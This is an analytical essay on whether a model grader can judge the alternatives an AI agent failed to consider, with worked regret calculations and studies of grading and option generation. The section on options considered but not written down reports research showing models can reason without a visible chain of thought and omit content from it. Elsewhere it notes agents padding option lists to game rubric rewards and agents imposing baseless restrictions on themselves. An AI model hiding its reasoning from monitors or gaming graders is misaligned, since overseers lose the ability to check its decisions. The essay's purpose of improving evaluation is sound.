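# Can a model grader judge the alternatives an agent failed to consider?

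## The alternatives criterion and the model that grades it

Decision quality is a framework from decision analysis, the applied study of how people choose under uncertainty. Analysts use it to judge a decision by how someone made it rather than how it turned out. One of its six requirements is a good set of alternatives. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, now make decisions too, and developers often have a second language model grade an agent's work against written criteria. If those criteria include the requirement about alternatives, that requirement is hard to grade because the most important options may be ones the agent never wrote down.

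### Decision quality

Outcomes are set aside because they depend partly on luck. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, give the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives safely, which does not make driving a good decision. Keelin, Schoemaker and Spetzler (2019), in the teaching booklet *Decision Quality*, add the driver who skips car insurance for a year and has no accident. They hold that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average, so outcomes are some evidence of decision quality, but weak evidence in any single case.

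*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, warns against scoring choices by their outcomes, which typically depend on events beyond the decision maker's control. A sensible choice can score badly just because the outcome reflects information the agent did not have. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026), which concerns agents that build predictive models, proposes scoring the agent's decision at every stage separately from the final result. It also proposes that the evaluator determine whether alternative decisions would have done better, which requires looking beyond what the agent wrote.

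The six requirements come from *Decision Quality*, a book by three consultants, Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016). An appropriate frame defines what the decision is about and what it leaves out. Creative alternatives are the things the decision maker could do. Relevant and reliable information covers what the decision maker knows or believes but cannot control. Clear values and tradeoffs establish what the decision maker wants and how much of one good thing to give up for another. Sound reasoning combines the alternatives, information and values to reach a choice. Commitment to action means somebody carries out that choice.

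A decision can be no better than the best alternative considered, however careful the reasoning. As Keelin and colleagues put it, "we can't choose an alternative we haven't thought of". Spetzler and colleagues describe a team at a multinational that was drawing up strategies for conservative bosses and was too embarrassed to present its one aggressive idea. After some coaxing the team presented it, and the analysis gave it four times the potential value of any other strategy on the list. Without that idea, the company could have compared the remaining strategies flawlessly and still ended up with at most a quarter of the available value. The story comes from consultants who sell a decision process, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

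The same authors say the options in a good set should be creative, significantly different from one another, feasible, compelling, and reasonable contenders for selection. The set should cover the full range of possible choices while remaining manageable. Four options are probably better than two, but twenty are not better than four, because someone has to analyse each one. The authors call patently inferior options "decoys" when they are included only to make another option look better.

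Decision analysts rate each requirement from 0 to 100%. On the *Slider Scale for Decision Quality*, published by the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group in 2016, 100% is the point where further improvement would not be worth the effort. Keelin and colleagues list "thinking of 100% as perfection" among the traps to avoid. A person choosing lunch may reach 100% on alternatives after a minute's thought, while a company choosing a factory site may need months.

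Keelin and colleagues also describe three points on the scale for alternatives. At 0%, the decision maker has few or no desirable options. At 50%, there are some good ones, but the decision maker is unsure whether better ones exist. At 100%, the decision maker has done everything reasonable to develop good alternatives, and respected others agree. A decision maker can move from 50% to 100% without changing the list of options. Two people could have the same four options but belong at different points on the scale because one barely looked for alternatives and the other looked hard and found nothing better. People normally use the scale to rate their own decision before they make it, so they know how hard they searched. An outside grader who arrives afterwards has to infer this from whatever the record contains.

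*Requirements of Decision Quality* (Strategic Decisions Group, 2016) describes the six requirements as a chain, so the decision as a whole is no better than its weakest link. If the alternatives are rated 30% and everything else 90%, the decision is rated 30%, not the average of the six.

### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria with rules for scoring each one. To grade an agent with it, a developer gives a language model the task, the record of what the agent wrote and did, and a criterion, and the model returns a verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, by default calls the model separately for each criterion, so that strong work on one criterion does not influence the verdict on the next. For a yes-or-no criterion, the grader returns one of three verdicts (met, not met or cannot tell), with a sentence or two citing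 evidence. The framework also allows criteria with several ordered levels, which would suit something like the 0 to 100% scale.

The software then combines the verdicts into one number. If every criterion describes something desirable, the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use comes down to

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

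where $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds criterion $k$ met and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. This is a weighted average, and so it departs from the weakest-link rule. Take a rubric with one equally weighted item for each of the six requirements. An agent that fails only on alternatives scores 5/6, or about 0.83, which looks respectable. A decision analyst would say that the decision is as bad as its alternatives. A developer who wants the analyst's version has to take the minimum instead, and then a wrong verdict on alternatives can sink the whole score.

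The score can be used to evaluate agents, either to compare them or to find weak spots, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items for each training question, and the rubric serves directly as the reward function. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on rubric scores in a similar way, and its average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The two uses carry different risks for the alternatives criterion, since an agent trained on the score may learn to pad its list of alternatives.

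Language models grade most criteria fairly well. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria the work satisfies and its accuracy on criteria the work doesn't satisfy, so random guessing gets 50%. The best score was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the same final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people.

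When model graders err, they are often too lenient. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents display, the grader matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items, each worth 0 to 2 points. The most common disagreement was the model giving two points where humans gave one.

### Counting options or judging the set

A developer can word a criterion for grading alternatives in two ways. The simpler version requires the agent to list a minimum number of options. The more ambitious version requires the considered set, meaning the options that the agent weighed as far as its record shows, to be good enough.

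*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) provides a working example of the count. Six language models had to trace alarms from simulated cloud software failures back to the faulty component. GPT-5 then graded 3,073 of the resulting records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One of these is anchoring, where the agent fixes on a single explanation too early. Under its checklist, the grader marks anchoring if the agent never listed at least two plausible alternatives. The fuller definition also covers agents that plan to explore several possibilities and then don't follow through. The alternatives here are diagnoses, but the criterion would work the same way for actions.

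One advantage of the count is that a grader can make it by reading and can quote the passage that settles it. When two authors checked 30 graded records, agreement across the whole list of failures was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Agents with an anchoring mark were also at least 45% less likely to name the right component or fault than agents without one. This is a correlation, and harder cases might produce both the anchoring and the wrong answers, but it suggests that the criterion is not purely cosmetic.

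Graders may also agree more on counting than on judging. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two grader models' verdicts on research reports. The models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as whether a report properly assesses strengths and limitations, and on 14.8% of those about enumeration. I would not rely much on this difference, because the enumeration figure is 4 disagreements out of 27 and they sorted the criteria by keyword.

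A hypothetical case shows the weakness of counting alternatives. An agent maintains a company's database, and the disk will be full in two days. The agent records three options: rent a larger disk, delete all the customer records, or shut the service down permanently. It rents the larger disk. A grader that counts alternatives passes the agent because it listed two besides the one it chose. But the agent had only one serious option, included the other two as filler, and never compared them.

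The word "plausible" in Riddell and colleagues' criterion is meant to stop agents from passing with absurd alternatives. A grader that applies it strictly rejects the two absurd options, finds no alternatives left, and fails the agent. This improves the criterion and is easy to apply, because the absurd options are on the page and the grader only has to recognise them. How well it works depends on how strict the grader is, and filler is often less obvious than deleting all the customer records. Requiring a set number of options can also encourage filler. The cloud study required each agent to submit exactly three ranked diagnoses, and the researchers noticed that models often added a second and third on weak evidence.

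Suppose the agent does better and considers renting a larger disk, moving the database to a bigger server, and compressing the largest tables. All three would work, and they differ in cost, speed and risk. This set would meet any reasonable minimum count, whether or not the criterion requires the alternatives to be "plausible". But suppose half of the disk holds old log files that nobody needs, which the agent could have deleted in a minute for free. Leaving out that option makes the set inadequate, even though the three options in it are fine.

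Most of the qualities that Spetzler and colleagues describe in a good set of alternatives apply to the options already on the list. A grader can look at the three disk options and ask whether each is feasible, whether each is a serious contender, and whether they really differ. But to judge whether the list covers the full range of possible choices, the grader has to compare it with everything that could have been on it. In the cloud study, that range was written down. The agents' instructions named the permitted fault types, five for one system and fifteen for the other, and a graph of each system contained its components. Neither an agent deciding what to do about a disk nor its grader has such a catalogue.

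Rubric grading usually ties verdicts to evidence in the text, which doesn't help here. The scoring instructions in *Agent-ValueBench* restrict the rater to observable behaviour. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a grader checks coding agents for 28 kinds of bad behaviour and flags one only when it finds specific evidence in the record. These rules sensibly guard against graders inventing faults, but they favour the agent by default when the fault is a missing option, because no passage in the record shows the agent failing to think of the log files.

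The high accuracy figures don't carry over to the alternatives criterion either. When Peng and colleagues built their test, they removed criteria that depended on missing outside information or that annotators could not label from the available evidence. One example is a requirement that a report use the "most up-to-date" information, which nobody can check without a fixed source or date. They removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. "The agent considered a good enough set of options" closely resembles the criteria they removed. To fail the disk agent, the grader would have to come up with the log files by itself, since it sees only a sensible comparison of three other options.

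## When an unmentioned option is a real miss

An agent leaves many options out of every decision, usually rightly. So if the grader does think of deleting the log files, it still has to check that the disk agent could have deleted them and that doing so would have been better than renting a larger disk.

Another hypothetical case, this one with numbers, makes the checks easier to follow. A company's contract with a parts supplier is about to expire, and an agent has to decide what to do. It considers renewing the contract for three years, worth 40 in whatever unit the company uses, and switching to a rival supplier, worth 55, and it decides to switch. Its record doesn't mention two other options. Building the parts in-house would be worth 30, and extending the current contract for six months, to allow time for a proper round of bids, would be worth 70. All four values are based on what a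 careful person could have known on the day, not on what happened later.

### What an absent option has to pass

A grader should not mark the agent down for leaving out the in-house plan, which is worse than both options it weighed. The extension looks like a miss, but it counts as one only if the agent could have chosen it. Texas McCombs, the business school of the University of Texas, counts an option as feasible if someone can implement it and it is under the decision maker's control. An extension needs the supplier's consent, so strictly speaking the agent's option was to ask for one, and the value of 70 has to allow for the chance that the supplier refuses.

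Permissions, tools and deadlines also limit what an agent can do, and its own account of those limits may be wrong. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems to notice and resolve. Ordinary limits such as quotas or permissions were enough to explain 160 of the 2,096 failures. In 18.9% of the remaining 1,936, the main problem was a restriction that the agent had imposed on itself without any basis in the task. One agent, for example, recorded a rejection as a requirement to wait for another record, and was still waiting days later. In another 21.3%, the agent failed to take an available action or to adjust one that wasn't working. So if the supply agent writes that company policy forbids extensions, the grader should check that the policy exists.

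Zhang and colleagues could check such claims because they had written the rules of each world. A grader without the rules can sometimes compare agents instead. When five systems ran in the same set-up, there were 425 cases where a system failed a problem in all three of its runs. In 305 of those cases, another system solved the problem at least once, so a solution was available.

Some limits are also more flexible than they seem. Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, observes that people tend to ignore an option that clearly meets four of their five constraints and narrowly misses the last, even though it may be much better than one that barely meets all five. People might raise their budget for the right extension, but they could not waive a legal ban.

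The absent option must also differ substantially from the ones the agent weighed. An agent that has weighed a 36-month renewal has in effect weighed a 35-month one. The six-month extension is also a kind of renewal, but it counts as distinct because its purpose is to avoid a long commitment, and the agent learns almost nothing about its value by weighing the three-year deal.

The option must also have been promising given what the agent could have known at the time, including facts it could have found out by asking. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), agents make plans while a human operator holds some of the relevant facts, and a hidden fact counts as relevant only if overlooking it lowers the plan's value. The benchmark also has a condition in which the agent receives every fact at the start. If an agent plans well in that condition but badly when it has to ask, it is failing at asking.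 By the same reasoning, if one email to the supplier would have revealed the price of an extension, the supply agent could have known the price.

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly what agents could have known. They reviewed 80 failures and found 35 in which the agent lacked key facts at the deadline. They then went back to saved points in those runs and tried a tool for comparing records, which the agent could still have used after reaching its limit on opening records directly. In 15 cases the tool produced the missing facts. Few graders can rerun an agent's environment like this, but those that can are able to test what the agent could have known instead of guessing.

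The last thing to check is whether the option was worth the cost of finding. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which a searcher faces several sources, each with an unknown reward, and pays a fee to learn what a source contains. Leaving delays aside, each source has a reservation price $z$, the value that solves

$$k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - z,\ 0)\big]$$

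where $k$ is the fee and $X$ is the unknown reward. The searcher tries the source with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward found so far is higher than the reservation price of every remaining source.

Suppose a call to the current supplier has an even chance of turning up the extension, worth 70, and otherwise turns up nothing. The agent already has the option of switching, worth 55. If the call costs 5, its reservation price is 60, so the agent should call. If the call costs 10, the reservation price drops to 50, and the agent is right not to call. A grader that knows the extension was available may still fail the agent, because the extension beats switching by 15 and the call would have cost only 10. But the agent had only an even chance of that gain, so the call was worth 7.5 on average, less than it cost.

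If finding the extension would have cost 20, the agent is excused even if it would certainly have found it, because the gain is only 15. The decision analysts' 100% mark works the same way.

Weitzman's searcher knows which sources exist, whereas an agent may never have thought of calling the supplier. The effort of finding the extension then includes thinking of the call. For a language model, that may take no more than a few extra lines of text, so effort is a poor excuse for missing an obvious option, though a better one for missing an option that only a long investigation would reveal.

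People often fail to think of options that they would consider good. Keeney and a colleague asked over 200 students at a German university to list ways of getting more out of a business internship. The students then ticked the ideas they would find useful on a master list of 31. On average they had thought of 6.66 themselves and ticked another 11.27, so their own lists held about 37% of the total. Only 44% had come up with the option that they later ranked highest, so the missing options were not just minor ones. Ticking a box takes no effort, and an intern can follow many of these suggestions at once, so the figures don't show how much value the students would have lost.

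### Missed-option regret

The cost of a miss depends on how much better the best available option was than the one the agent chose. Let $A$ be the set of options open to the agent, $v(a)$ the value of option $a$ on what the agent could have known, and $c$ the option it chose. Missed-option regret is

$$r = \max_{a \in A} v(a) - v(c)$$

For the supply agent, this is 70 − 55 = 15.

An agent can also lose value by choosing badly among the options it did consider. If $S$ is the considered set, the regret splits into two parts:

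$$r = \Big[\max_{a \in A} v(a) - \max_{a \in S} v(a)\Big] + \Big[\max_{a \in S} v(a) - v(c)\Big]$$

The supply agent picked the better of the two options it considered, so all 15 points of its regret come from missing the extension. If it had renewed the contract instead, its regret would have been 30, half from missing the extension and half from picking the worse option. Only the half from the missing extension belongs under the alternatives criterion, because the bad pick is a failure of reasoning. Some studies measure only the loss from picking. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), which is about choosing fixes for failed agents, defines "decision regret" as the value lost by the chosen fix and keeps the set of candidate fixes the same throughout.

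The grader can't compute $r$ because it doesn't have $A$. It has its own list $G$, which contains everything the agent weighed plus whatever the grader adds, and its own valuations $\hat v$. Its estimate is

$$\hat r = \max_{a \in G} \hat v(a) - \hat v(c)$$

### Ignorance makes the grader lenient

Assume for now that the grader values every option exactly and lists only options that were really open to the agent. Then everything in $G$ is also in $A$, so the best option in $G$ can't be worth more than the best option in $A$. Subtracting the value of the chosen option from both gives

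$$\hat r = \max_{a \in G} v(a) - v(c) \ \le\ \max_{a \in A} v(a) - v(c) = r$$

The estimate never exceeds the true regret, and equals it only if the grader's list includes an option as good as the best one available.

If a grader adds only the in-house plan to the agent's two options, switching is still the best option on its list, at 55. The grader therefore calculates a regret of 0, even though it correctly named an option the agent left out. A grader that lists the extension calculates a regret of 15. Adding more real options to either list can raise the estimate but can't lower it.

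Under these assumptions, a positive estimate is more trustworthy than a zero. If the grader finds a regret of 15, the agent lost at least 15, but if it finds 0, either the agent missed nothing or the grader missed the same option. How often the grader misses it too depends on how good the grader is at thinking of options.

The uncertainty goes away when somebody can list all the options, as in the cloud study. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this on purpose in a benchmark for scientific agents. Each question about what to do next comes with four candidate actions, and the model only has to choose among them. That makes scoring easier, but the model no longer has to think of the options itself, which is what the alternatives criterion is meant to grade.

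### Noise and invented options make it harsh

Real graders don't value options exactly. Even if each valuation is right on average, the random errors don't cancel out, because the grader compares the agent's choice with whichever option has the highest estimate, and an option is more likely to rank highest if its error is positive.

To prove this, let $b$ be the option on the grader's list that is truly best. Whatever the errors are, the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the estimate for $b$. Taking averages,

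$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in G} \hat v(a)\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(b)\big] = \max_{a \in G} v(a)$$

The estimate for the agent's chosen option is right on average, so the estimated regret includes the full excess. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for decision makers, who should expect the option they choose to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased.

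The effect can be large. If three options have the same true value and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate exceeds that value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 10 on the supply scale, the grader assigns an average regret of 8.5 points to an agent that picks one of the three, though the true regret is zero. That average rises to about 15 points with 10 equally good options and about 20 with 30. Listing more options makes the grader less likely to overlook the best one but gives it more chances to overrate one.

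The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in the original paper, put the expected disappointment for three options at 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Disappointment is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the option that won. The grader over-penalizes the agent by the amount the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, which is never larger than the disappointment. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the same distinction in *Valuing Winners* for experiments in which a company adopts whichever treatment performed best.

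This excess does not reliably make up for the options a grader leaves out. If the grader that considers only renewing, switching and building in-house makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 in each valuation, its average estimate of the regret rises from 0 to about 1, while the true regret is still 15. Noise does the most harm to agents that chose well among several close options, and it does little to reveal that an agent missed a much better one.

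Invented options can do more damage than noise. Suppose the grader invents a clause in the current contract that would let the company leave early with compensation, and values leaving early at 90. It then assigns the agent a regret of 90 − 55 = 35, which is 20 more than the true regret. If the agent had found and chosen the extension, its true regret would be 0, but the grader would still assign it 20. The lower bound no longer holds because $G$ contains an option that is not in $A$.

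Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction for noise. The grader starts with the typical value of similar options and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. Suppose such options are worth about 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the grader's error on an unfamiliar option has a standard deviation of 20. The grader should then lower an estimate of 90 to 58. If the value of switching is well established at 55, the charge falls from 35 to 3.

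That correction addresses errors in value, but someone still has to read the contract to see whether the clause exists. A grader that can't read it should at least reduce the penalty. If it estimates a one-in-ten chance that the clause exists, the penalty should be 3.5 instead of 35, before any correction for noise.

Another remedy is to value the winning option again. *Repairs for Whom?* used one set of trial runs to select a fix and a separate set to estimate each fix's value. A grader could use one set of valuations to pick the strongest missing option and a fresh set to compare it with the agent's choice. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the errors that helped the option win no longer inflate its estimated value. The estimated regret then can't exceed the true regret on average, provided the options are real. But independent errors are hard to get from a single model.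 If its first valuations wrongly assume that suppliers always grant extensions, its second set probably will too.

### Considered but not written down

The supply agent's record doesn't mention the extension, but the agent may have considered it. That possibility doesn't affect the total regret, which depends only on what was available and what the agent chose, but it does matter for the alternatives criterion. If the agent considered the extension and wrongly rejected it, the 15 points come from a failure of reasoning. If it had a good reason to reject the extension, such as knowing that the supplier was close to bankruptcy, the grader's value of 70 is wrong.

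Graders used to have better reason to ignore this possibility. Language models typically write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Older models needed it for most hard problems, but newer models need it less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked several properties that help an overseer catch a model's bad behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

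One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports the results as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about 6. The test didn't cover business decisions, but a person can think of a contract extension and dismiss it in seconds, so a model with this ability could easily do the same without writing anything about it.

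OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to early training, when a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

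They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. AISI tested this by telling models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. The results show that an agent could deliberately leave an option out of its record, but not that agents often do.

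There is also evidence that when an agent doesn't mention an option, it often paid no attention to it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where agents would come across them, then examined the attempts in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of these attempts, for both models tested. The paper concludes that the agents ignored the solution rather than rejecting it as a possible trap. This is the more natural reading, since it would be odd to turn down a ready-made solution without comment. But the classification relies on the agents' written reasoning, where a silent rejection would look the same.

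A grader can also go wrong by assuming that the agent considered an option it didn't mention. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that infer what people want from what they choose. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. Similarly, a grader that assumes the supply agent considered and rejected the extension may conclude that the extension had some hidden drawback. If the grader then lowers the extension's value from 70 to below 55, it will no longer find any regret.

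Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considered only routes ending at a goal square, and so missed a route that avoided all the lava on the map. A robot that assumed the person had considered and rejected the better route inferred badly wrong preferences, and so performed worse. In their other simulations, which used randomly generated sets of options, the median loss from a wrong assumption about what the person had considered was zero.

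The grader can also ask the supply agent which other options it considered and why it dropped them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors did better when someone asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. Asking directly about the extension could lead the agent to make up a reason. If the agent mentions the extension unprompted and explains that the supplier refused one last year, the grader can look for the refusal in the company's correspondence. If the agent doesn't mention it, the grader has somewhat better grounds for treating the extension as a miss, though a model's account of its unwritten reasoning may be incomplete.

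## How the grader's own list of options limits its score

A grader working without outside help must first come up with the supply agent's missing extension. It then compares its own list with the agent's considered set to see which ideas the agent already had. This step, called matching, requires recognising the same option in different words. Next, the grader values the remaining options by checking that the agent could have chosen each one and estimating how much better it would have been. Finally, it turns the result into a score, for instance by failing the agent if the estimated regret is above some limit.

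The grader can go wrong about the extension at any of these steps. It may never think of the extension, or it may count it as part of the three-year renewal because both prolong the same contract. It may value the extension at 56, one point above switching, because it wrongly expects the supplier to refuse. Or it may get all of this right and still pass the agent because the rest of the decision looks careful.

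Let $M$ mean that the agent missed a particular worthwhile option. Let $L$ mean that the grader lists this option, $N$ that it recognises the option as new, $V$ that it values the option highly enough to matter, and $D$ that it lowers the score as a result. The chance of catching the miss is

$$P(\text{catch}\mid M) = P(L\mid M)\;P(N\mid L,M)\;P(V\mid N,L,M)\;P(D\mid V,N,L,M)$$

Each factor is the chance that one step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. No factor can be more than 1, so the product can't be more than $P(L\mid M)$, the grader's option recall on the decisions where the agent missed something. If the grader lists the missed option half the time and gets each later step right 90% of the time, it catches 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%, of misses. Perfect matching, valuing and scoring would raise that only to 50%.

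A grader can also reach the right verdict by accident. It may overlook the extension, invent an exit clause in the contract, and fail the agent for ignoring that clause. The verdict is correct because the agent did miss the extension, but inventing clauses will also lead the grader to fail agents that missed nothing. A developer who checks only the verdicts, not the reasons, will overestimate how many misses the grader finds.

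### Recall on the agent's misses

A grader's recall over a large batch of decisions usually overestimates the highest score it can reach. The options an agent misses are mostly hard to think of, and they are often hard for the grader to think of too.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with one option that matters. The agent and the grader independently have a 90% chance each of thinking of that option in the 500 easy decisions, and a 10% chance each in the 500 hard ones. The grader lists the option in 450 easy decisions and 50 hard ones, so its recall is 50%. The agent misses the option in 50 easy decisions and 450 hard ones. The grader lists it in 45 of those 50 and 45 of those 450, so it catches 90 of the agent's 500 misses, or 18%.

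More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the option comes to mind in a given decision, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across decisions. Then

$$P(L\mid M) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.16, so the grader lists 18% of the agent's misses. If every option had the same 0.5 chance of coming to mind, the variance would be zero and the grader would list half of them. The drop from 50% to 18% comes entirely from some options being easier to think of than others.

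Better models don't necessarily raise the share of the agent's missed options that the grader lists. If the agent and the grader both reach a recall of 0.99 on the easy decisions and stay at 0.1 on the hard ones, overall recall rises to 54.5%, but the grader now lists only 11% of what the agent misses. This is because the agent misses fewer options than before, and nearly all of those it still misses belong to the hard decisions.

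Repetition helps more. If the grader makes ten independent attempts at each decision and keeps every option it produces, its chance of listing a hard option rises from 10% to 65%. It then lists about 69% of the options the agent missed. However, the longer list also gives the grader more options to overrate.

Ten attempts don't help the grader find an option that the model never produces. If the chance in the hard half drops from 0.1 to zero, the agent misses the option in 550 decisions, 500 of them hard. The grader finds 8% of these misses in one attempt and at most 9% in any number of attempts, because it never finds the hard ones.

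### Weaker, equal and stronger graders

The 18% figure applies when the grader is as good as the agent and finds the same things hard, which is roughly the case when a developer uses one model for both jobs. Other graders do better or worse depending on which options they are good at finding. In the original example, 10% of the agent's misses are easy and 90% are hard, so a grader's recall on them is one tenth of its chance of finding an option in the easy half plus nine tenths of its chance in the hard half. The graders in this table are hypothetical.

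| Grader | Chance, easy half | Chance, hard half | Overall recall | Recall on the agent's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the agent | 0.6 | 0.02 | 31% | 8% |
| Equal to the agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 18% |
| Stronger on easy decisions only | 1.0 | 0.1 | 55% | 19% |
| Stronger on hard decisions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% | 54% |
| Weaker overall, with different strengths | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% | 56% |

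A grader that became perfect on the easy half would gain one percentage point. The last grader in the table lists fewer good options than the agent on average, but it finds more of the agent's misses than any other grader there because it does well where the agent does badly. A developer choosing a grader for this criterion will therefore learn more by testing it on options the agent has missed than by measuring its general ability.

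Much stronger graders may also list options that weren't worth the agent's effort to find, and those don't count as misses.

### How incomplete people's lists are

Researchers measured how many options people think of long before anyone used a language model as a grader. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises several years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma. In one, students acted as representatives to the campus parking committee and listed every action they could think of to ease the parking shortage. The researchers arranged the actions in a tree and collected ratings of their value. A typical student listed 11.2 actions, two or three of which scored above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The full tree contained 25 actions that good, so the student had found about a tenth of them.

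Only 7% of the students thought of the best action, which was to improve the local trolley and transit services. The second best, a high-rise car park worth 77.5, occurred to 63%, but the student newspaper was giving it a lot of publicity at the time. No other action in the top ten occurred to more than 10%.

If one student graded another, and every student had the same chance of thinking of a given action, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the grader would list on average 12% of the top ten actions and 9% of those the other student missed. A student who picks the car park without thinking of the transit services has a missed-option regret of 22.5 points, which a fellow student would fail to see 93% of the time.

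A decision maker doesn't need all 25 good actions, and the 45-point line is arbitrary, as Gettys acknowledges. The result for the single best action doesn't depend on that line or on the assumption that someone needs all 25.

The students also didn't realise how much they had missed. When the researchers asked how many good actions they had failed to think of, typical answers were between 2.5 and 5, but they had missed more than 20. Gettys blames memory for both errors, because a person who can't retrieve an option also can't count it when estimating what is missing.

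Money made little difference. In a follow-up, one group could earn up to a dollar per action, depending on its quality, and did about as well as an unpaid group. Another group earned 50 cents per action regardless of quality and did somewhat better, but the students still found only two or three good ones. After a week's rest, they mostly produced minor variations on their earlier ideas. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published *An evaluation of human act generation performance* in a journal on decision making.

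The Oklahoma research also found that people who received a general strategy could usually turn it into specific actions, but people who received one specific action rarely worked back to the strategy behind it, and so rarely found the strategy's other uses. An agent's record consists mostly of specific options, such as renting a larger disk. If models resemble people in this respect, reading the record before thinking of its own options will not widen the grader's list much.

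Some people do much better. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. They listed 26 actions each on average, about twice as many as undergraduates had listed for the parking problem. The graduates also beat undergraduates on a second problem where knowledge of the department was of little use, so that knowledge may not fully explain their advantage. They scored about twice as high as undergraduates on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for many different uses of an everyday object. The researchers concluded that this ability explained much of the advantage and left the effect of expertise open. Earlier studies had found car mechanics and curriculum advisers nearly as poor as novices at listing possible explanations in their own fields.

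Engelmann and Gettys also point out that experts who are very good at evaluating options can still choose only from the ones they generate. A grader has the same limitation, however well it judges what the agent wrote.

### What language models come up with

Models can write good options when told what kind to write. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 moral dilemmas, each with two opposing choices, and added two more options to each. One was a compromise that keeps something important from both sides. The other reframed the dilemma, for example by bringing in a person the original choices ignored. For 164 of the dilemmas, people with graduate-level education wrote the extra options, and the researchers asked models to write their own versions.

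Evaluators then compared human options with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, none of which is still current. The human compromises won 29% of their comparisons, while each model's won 57% or 58%. Human reframed options won 24%, and the models' won between 54% and 68%. But on feasibility, GPT-5's reframed options did no better than the human ones, and Qwen's did worse.

This is encouraging about the quality of models' ideas but doesn't measure option recall. The prompts gave the models a general strategy by asking for one compromise and one reframing, and the researchers didn't check how many other worthwhile options existed. A grader judging the disk agent gets no similar hint that it should look for things to delete.

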